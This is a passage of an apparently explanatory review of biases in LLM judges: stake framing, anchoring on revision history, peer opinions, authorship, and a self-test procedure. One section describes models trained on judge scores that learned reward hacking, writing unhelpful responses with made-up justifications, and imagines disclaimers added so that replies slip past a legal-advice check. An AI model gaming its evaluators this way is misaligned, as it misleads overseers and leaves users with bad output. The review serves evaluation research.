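Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether judges become more lenient when they know what a bad verdict will do to the model that wrote the response. They collected 1,520 responses before judging began and kept them fixed. The prompts came from HarmBench and WildGuard, which test a model's safety, and from MT-Bench, which consists of ordinary questions. A quarter of the responses are good answers, a quarter refusals and a quarter openly harmful. The rest are borderline, such as a list of facts about dangerous household chemicals without any safety advice.

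Three judges labelled every response safe or unsafe under four system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a request. The plain one just called the model a helpful assistant. The other three added that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent removal, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. This makes 1,520 × 3 × 4 = 18,240 judgements. The researchers measured the effect of each framing by the *verdict shift*:

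ΔV = (100/N) × Σ (vᵢ with framing − vᵢ without framing)

Here N is the number of responses, and vᵢ is 1 if the judge calls response i unsafe and 0 if it calls it safe. A negative shift means that the judge became more lenient. The shifts were mostly largest on the borderline answers, where the judges gave these shares of "unsafe" verdicts:

| Judge | Benchmark | Plain | Retraining | Removal | Deployment |
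|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

The researchers emphasise DeepSeek-R1's drop from 33.1% to 23.3%, or about 15 of 150 answers, under the deployment framing. They had expected this framing to make judges stricter. They speculate that training has made models avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important.

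DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before its verdict, so the researchers searched that text for words related to retraining, shutdown, deployment and other consequences. They found none and concluded that people can't detect this bias by reading a judge's reasoning.

### How strong the evidence for leniency is

The main statistical argument is a count across 72 combinations of three judges, four kinds of response, three framings and the two safety benchmarks. Gupta and colleagues count 58 with a shift of zero or below, which would be very unlikely if each were a coin flip. However, their full results show 46 negative shifts, 10 zeros and 16 positive shifts, so the count should be 56. The zeros also aren't evidence of leniency, because most of them come from one judge that never called a refusal unsafe under any prompt and so couldn't become more lenient.

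A split of 46 to 16 would still be very unlikely for independent coin flips, but these results aren't independent, because all three framings are compared with the same plain run. If a judge happened to call unusually many answers unsafe in that run, all three framings would look lenient. The researchers report no second plain run that would show how much the rates vary by chance. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which ran at a temperature of 0.6, while the other two judges ran at 0.

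Leniency isn't always a mistake. Of the 46 negative shifts, 21 are on good answers and refusals, where fewer "unsafe" verdicts mean fewer false alarms. For Qwen2.5-72B on HarmBench, each framing lowered the share of good answers the model judged unsafe from 10% to 7.3%. The borderline answers are ambiguous by design, so it's hard to say which verdict on them is right.

The individual results show an average shift of 1.6 points toward leniency across both safety benchmarks, with 2.7 on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard. The paper's summary reports larger mean shifts across the same benchmarks, from 2.6 to 3.0 points for the three framings. On WildGuard, Qwen2.5-72B became slightly stricter on average.

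Results on MT-Bench, which is not part of the 72, are less uniform. DeepSeek-V3 labeled 73.8% of the flawed answers unsafe with the plain prompt and 61.3% with the deployment framing, a larger shift than the reported peak. But it became stricter toward refusals under every framing, by 4 to 11 points. "Unsafe" is an odd label for a refusal to answer an ordinary question, so the judge may have used it to mean "bad".

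Even where the shift is real, the consequences described in the prompt may not have caused it. Each framed prompt adds two sentences that are marked as important context and also describe the evaluation, and the researchers didn't test an equally long note about something irrelevant. Threats and rewards moved the verdicts in much the same direction, as one would expect if any such note made these judges a little more lenient.

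The search of the reasoning is weak evidence too. The search terms include "consequence" and "production", and it would be surprising if neither word had appeared in its ordinary sense in thousands of analyses of harmful requests, so the search may not have worked as intended. The number of analyses is also unclear, because the paper reports 4,560 framed judgements by DeepSeek-R1 but lists only 3,460 in its full results. Even a working keyword search can't show that the judge was unaware of the framing.

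The study still gives a developer good reason to keep consequences out of the prompt, because they can't help the judge and may make it miss borderline failures. It doesn't show how large the effect would be for current judges, because all three models are several generations old and none was checking constraints.

### Earlier scores and the word "revision"

In many systems, a reply that fails a check goes back to the model for revision and then to the judge again, often with its history attached. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether this history affects the new score. They had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more means acceptance, using three prompts. One contained no history, another included a statement that the text was a revision, and the third added an attempt number and an earlier score,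 chosen at random between 0 and 3.99. They ran each combination of model, text and prompt 100 times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 192,000 calls.

The table shows how the results changed between the prompt without history and the one with the full history:

| Judge | Change in score | Change in acceptance rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
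| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For seven of the eight judges, the 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero, although two of those effects are tiny. The evidence is much better than the stakes study's because the researchers repeated every call many times and based their intervals on differences between texts.

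The word "revision" can lower a score by itself. GPT-4.1's scores for one piece of creative writing averaged 5.00 without history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full history, so the note accounted for about a third of the drop. The rest came from the earlier score, the attempt number or both. Their effects can't be separated because no prompt included the earlier score alone.

The size of the earlier score had no consistent effect. On the creative text, GPT-4.1 gave almost the same score whether the earlier one was 1.0 or 3.9, but on a summary, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new one by 0.27. All the earlier scores were below the acceptance threshold, which meant the text had failed before, so the study can't show whether a high earlier score would make a judge too generous.

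A second experiment, on 441 marketing messages, is more relevant because verdicts on constraints are labels. People had labelled each message compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them, and GPT-4.1 judged those again. It corrected 48 labels without any history and 51 when the prompt presented the case as a revision, but only 25 when the prompt also gave the attempt number and the earlier wrong label.

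The researchers put a wrong label in the history for the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 got 167 of these right without the history and 150 with it. In 17 cases, it replaced a right label with the wrong one in its prompt.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried two remedies with GPT-4.1, an instruction to analyse each criterion before judging and a warning to disregard the history. They tested both on the 219 messages and on one of the 20 scored texts:

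| Prompt | Change in score on one summary | Change in accuracy on 219 messages | Right labels that became the wrong one shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.43 | −7.8 points | 17 of 167 |
| Analysis first | −0.63 | −5.5 points | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | −0.46 | 0.0 points | 7 of 163 |

Analysis didn't make the judge more independent on either task. The warning seems to have worked for labels but not for the scored summary. It may not have removed the whole effect on labels, because the 95% interval extends about five points on either side of zero. Seven messages still took on the wrong label, which suggests that some influence remained.

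### When the judge reads other opinions

Other models' opinions can affect an evaluation twice. They can persuade a model to change its answer, and they can then persuade the judge that rates the new answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, separate the two effects. If J is a judge's rating, y₀ the original answer and y₁ the revised one, the total change is

[J(y₁) − J(y₀)] + [J(y₁ with opinions) − J(y₁)]

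Suppose a judge scores the original answer 5. The model then adopts a mistake from the other opinions, and the judge scores the new answer 2 when given only the answer but 3 when also given the opinions. Including the opinions makes a three-point drop in quality look like a two-point drop.

The researchers asked four small open models 1,500 questions with known answers, then asked again after showing the models six opinions. When all six opinions gave the same wrong answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the estimated support for that answer rose from 14% to 33%. Judges then rated each revised answer from 1 to 5, once without the opinions and once with them. The judges returned only a number, so they couldn't discuss the opinions before rating.

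To compare judges, the researchers estimated a number γ for each of them from its ratings. It is positive if the judge rates the same answer higher when all the visible opinions are correct and lower when all are wrong. On TruthfulQA, the results were:

| Judge | γ |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 |

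With a γ of 0.64, six correct opinions nearly double the odds of a rating above any given level (e^0.64 ≈ 1.9), and six wrong opinions nearly halve those odds. The two OpenAI models' values were calculated separately, so only their signs can be compared with the other models' values.

Because judges move in opposite directions, a developer can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, and an average over several judges may hide it. The reason the directions differ is unclear. A judge with a positive γ may use the correct opinions as a reference, while one with a negative γ may be approving wrong answers because six people agree with them. Guerra and colleagues' model can't confirm either explanation because it doesn't account for whether the rated answer agrees with the opinions.

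The judges weren't very good at the task to begin with. Without the correct answer in the prompt, they scored correct answers 3.9 on average and wrong ones 2.3. With it, the averages were 4.9 and 1.6. A judge that has this much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones has much more reason to rely on other people's opinions than one checking whether a reply mentions 14 days.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which covers twelve types of bias in choosing between two responses. Most involve changing a response, for example by making it longer or adding a made-up citation. Two leave both responses unchanged and add text around them. One adds a statement that 90% of people prefer the worse response, and the other adds a short phrase between the responses that makes the second look like the result of further thought.

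The benchmark measures sensitivity as the share of correct choices that become wrong. With the claim about 90% of people, this share was 8.8% for o4-mini, 15.1% for DeepSeek-R1, 19.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the inserted phrase, it ranged from 8.5% to 13.5% across the same four models. The two models least affected by the majority claim both reason at length before they answer, but they are also more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

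Sensitivity exaggerates the problem because it leaves out choices that change from wrong to right. Across all twelve types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 choices from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. Its sensitivity was 10.2%, but its accuracy fell by only about two points. Many of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs. For Qwen3-8B, the counts were 766 and 303, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

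### Authorship and claims inside the judged text

An author's name may also change a judge's verdict. Ye and colleagues count it as a bias when the verdict changes because the judge is shown a well-known model's name instead of an alias. According to Kapetanovic and colleagues, an experiment by Germani and Spitale found that models' agreement with identical text fell from 95% to 15% when the stated source changed. The task in that experiment was different from constraint checking, but the author's name is easy to leave out of a judge's prompt.

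Claims inside the judged text are harder to remove, and training can teach a model to write them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a judge's score as the reward. The judges were versions of Qwen3 trained to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which also graded the results.

Models trained with judges that scored without reasoning earned higher and higher scores from those judges but lower ones from gpt-oss-120b. This is typical of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to satisfy the measure instead of doing the task. gpt-oss-120b gave very high scores to models trained with judges that reasoned first.

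But these high ratings were misleading. The trained models had learned to give unhelpful responses with made-up reasons why those responses were appropriate. Gpt-oss-120b accepted the reasons even though its scoring prompt included a rule against outputs that aim for a high score. The responses also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With that judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

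The judges in this experiment scored general quality, so the result may not fully apply to constraints. If a reply has to mention a 14-day return period, an explanation can't substitute for mentioning it. A ban on legal advice is easier to get around, because a model trained to pass the judge's check could learn to add "This is general information, not legal advice" to every reply. If the judge accepts that disclaimer, the measured failure rate falls but customers still get legal advice.

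### What the first call passes to the second

In two-call judging, the analysis from the reasoning call becomes part of the context for the ruling call. Unlike a remark about authorship, this analysis is supposed to influence the verdict. Quotations from the reply should count, but conclusions that go beyond the quoted evidence should not, so the reasoning prompt for the kettle reply forbade a verdict.

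None of these experiments tested how readily a ruling call adopts a verdict stated in its notes. The closest is the marketing-message experiment, where GPT-4.1 corrected 48 wrong labels without the history and 25 with it. The repair rate used in the break-even condition fell from 0.22 to 0.11.

However, hiding the first verdict doesn't necessarily make the second more accurate. Without the history, GPT-4.1 also mislabeled 52 of the 219 items the classifier had labeled correctly. It ended up with 215 right labels out of 441, four fewer than the classifier. GPT-4.1 would probably have kept more of the classifier's right labels if it had seen them. If that had prevented at least 24 of the 52 mistakes, GPT-4.1 would have been more accurate with the history than without it. The researchers showed it only wrong labels, so nobody knows whether it would have been.

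Hiding the first verdict from the second judge is therefore most useful when the second judge is good enough to correct the first, or when the developer treats agreement between them as a sign of confidence. Their agreement means much less if the second judge has seen the first verdict.

A developer who wants to limit framing has three main options:

| Option | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
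| Leave the metadata out | Certain to work for whatever the developer removes | May also remove useful information |
| Tell the judge to ignore it | Helped with labels but not with one scored text | Needs a new test for each judge and task |
| Pass on evidence without a conclusion | Existing designs use it, but no test isolates its effect | The choice and wording of the evidence can still suggest a verdict |

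Leaving metadata out has the best support, because it can't affect the verdict if it isn't in the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend this wherever the workflow allows it. It doesn't need a second call, since a few lines of code can remove an earlier score or an author's name. If the information might be useful, the judge can give one verdict without it and then another with it. Guerra and colleagues suggest this order for opinions from other models. A large difference between the two verdicts would be a reason to have a person check the reply.

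Instructing the judge to ignore the metadata added only about 6% to the tokens in the anchoring study, but it isn't reliable enough to replace removing the metadata. It makes more sense where removal is impossible, as with a claim inside the reply. But the scoring prompt in the training study already had a similar rule, and the trained models got around it.

There are reasonable arguments for passing on evidence without a conclusion. The Tribunal's auditor isn't given the proposed conclusion, and CreaEval's ruling model receives notes instead of the response. But both systems differ from a single judge in several other ways, so their results don't isolate the effect of hiding the conclusion. Notes can also imply a verdict without stating one, as a paraphrase of the sentence on consumer law can, though exact quotations leave less room for this.

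The reasoning call could also pass on only the passages of the judged text that bear on the constraint. This might keep a reply's claims about its own quality from influencing the ruling call, but the reasoning call would still process those claims and might then leave out the sentence that breaks the rule.

Developers who train their own judge can include examples of all these biases in the training data. In the study that introduced JudgeBiasBench, doing so lowered the sensitivity of Qwen2.5-7B from 26.9% to 10.8%, while similar training without such examples lowered it only to 20.7%. But the judge trained on these examples was right on 77.4% of the biased pairs and only 72.1% of the original ones. A judge that ignored the added cues should do about equally well on both. In most of the biased pairs, the cue favours the worse response, so the judge has probably learned to count it against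 a response. It could therefore mark down a good reply that includes a citation.

### Testing a judge before use

A shop can run its own neutrality test in an afternoon:

1. Collect real replies, including plenty of borderline ones, since framing seems to matter most there.
2. Judge all of them twice with the plain prompt to see how many verdicts change by chance.
3. Judge them again with each kind of framing the judge will meet in practice, and once with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.
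4. Calculate the verdict shift for each run and count the changes in both directions.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which run produced which verdict label the replies whose verdict changed.

Suppose the shop tests the remark about its most experienced agent on 200 replies and the rule against legal advice. It counts "not met" as 1 and the other two verdicts as 0. The results, which are invented, are:

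| Compared with the first plain run | Newly failed | Newly passed | ΔV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second plain run | 4 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 5 | 4 | +0.5 |
| Remark about the agent | 3 | 11 | −4.0 |

For the remark, the shift is 100 × (3 − 11)/200 = −4 points. If the remark had no effect, each of the 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that the remark makes the judge more lenient.

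The shop's lawyer then reads the 14 replies. Of the 11 that newly pass, eight give legal advice and three don't. Of the three that newly fail, one gives legal advice and two don't. The remark therefore makes ten correct verdicts wrong and corrects four, which lowers accuracy by three points. The eight missed failures probably worry the shop more than the two new false alarms.

A test with 200 replies can reliably detect only shifts of about five percentage points or more, according to the formula for comparing two designs when 7% of verdicts change. Detecting a two-percentage-point shift would take about 1,400 replies. If the remark serves no purpose, deleting it is easier than testing it.
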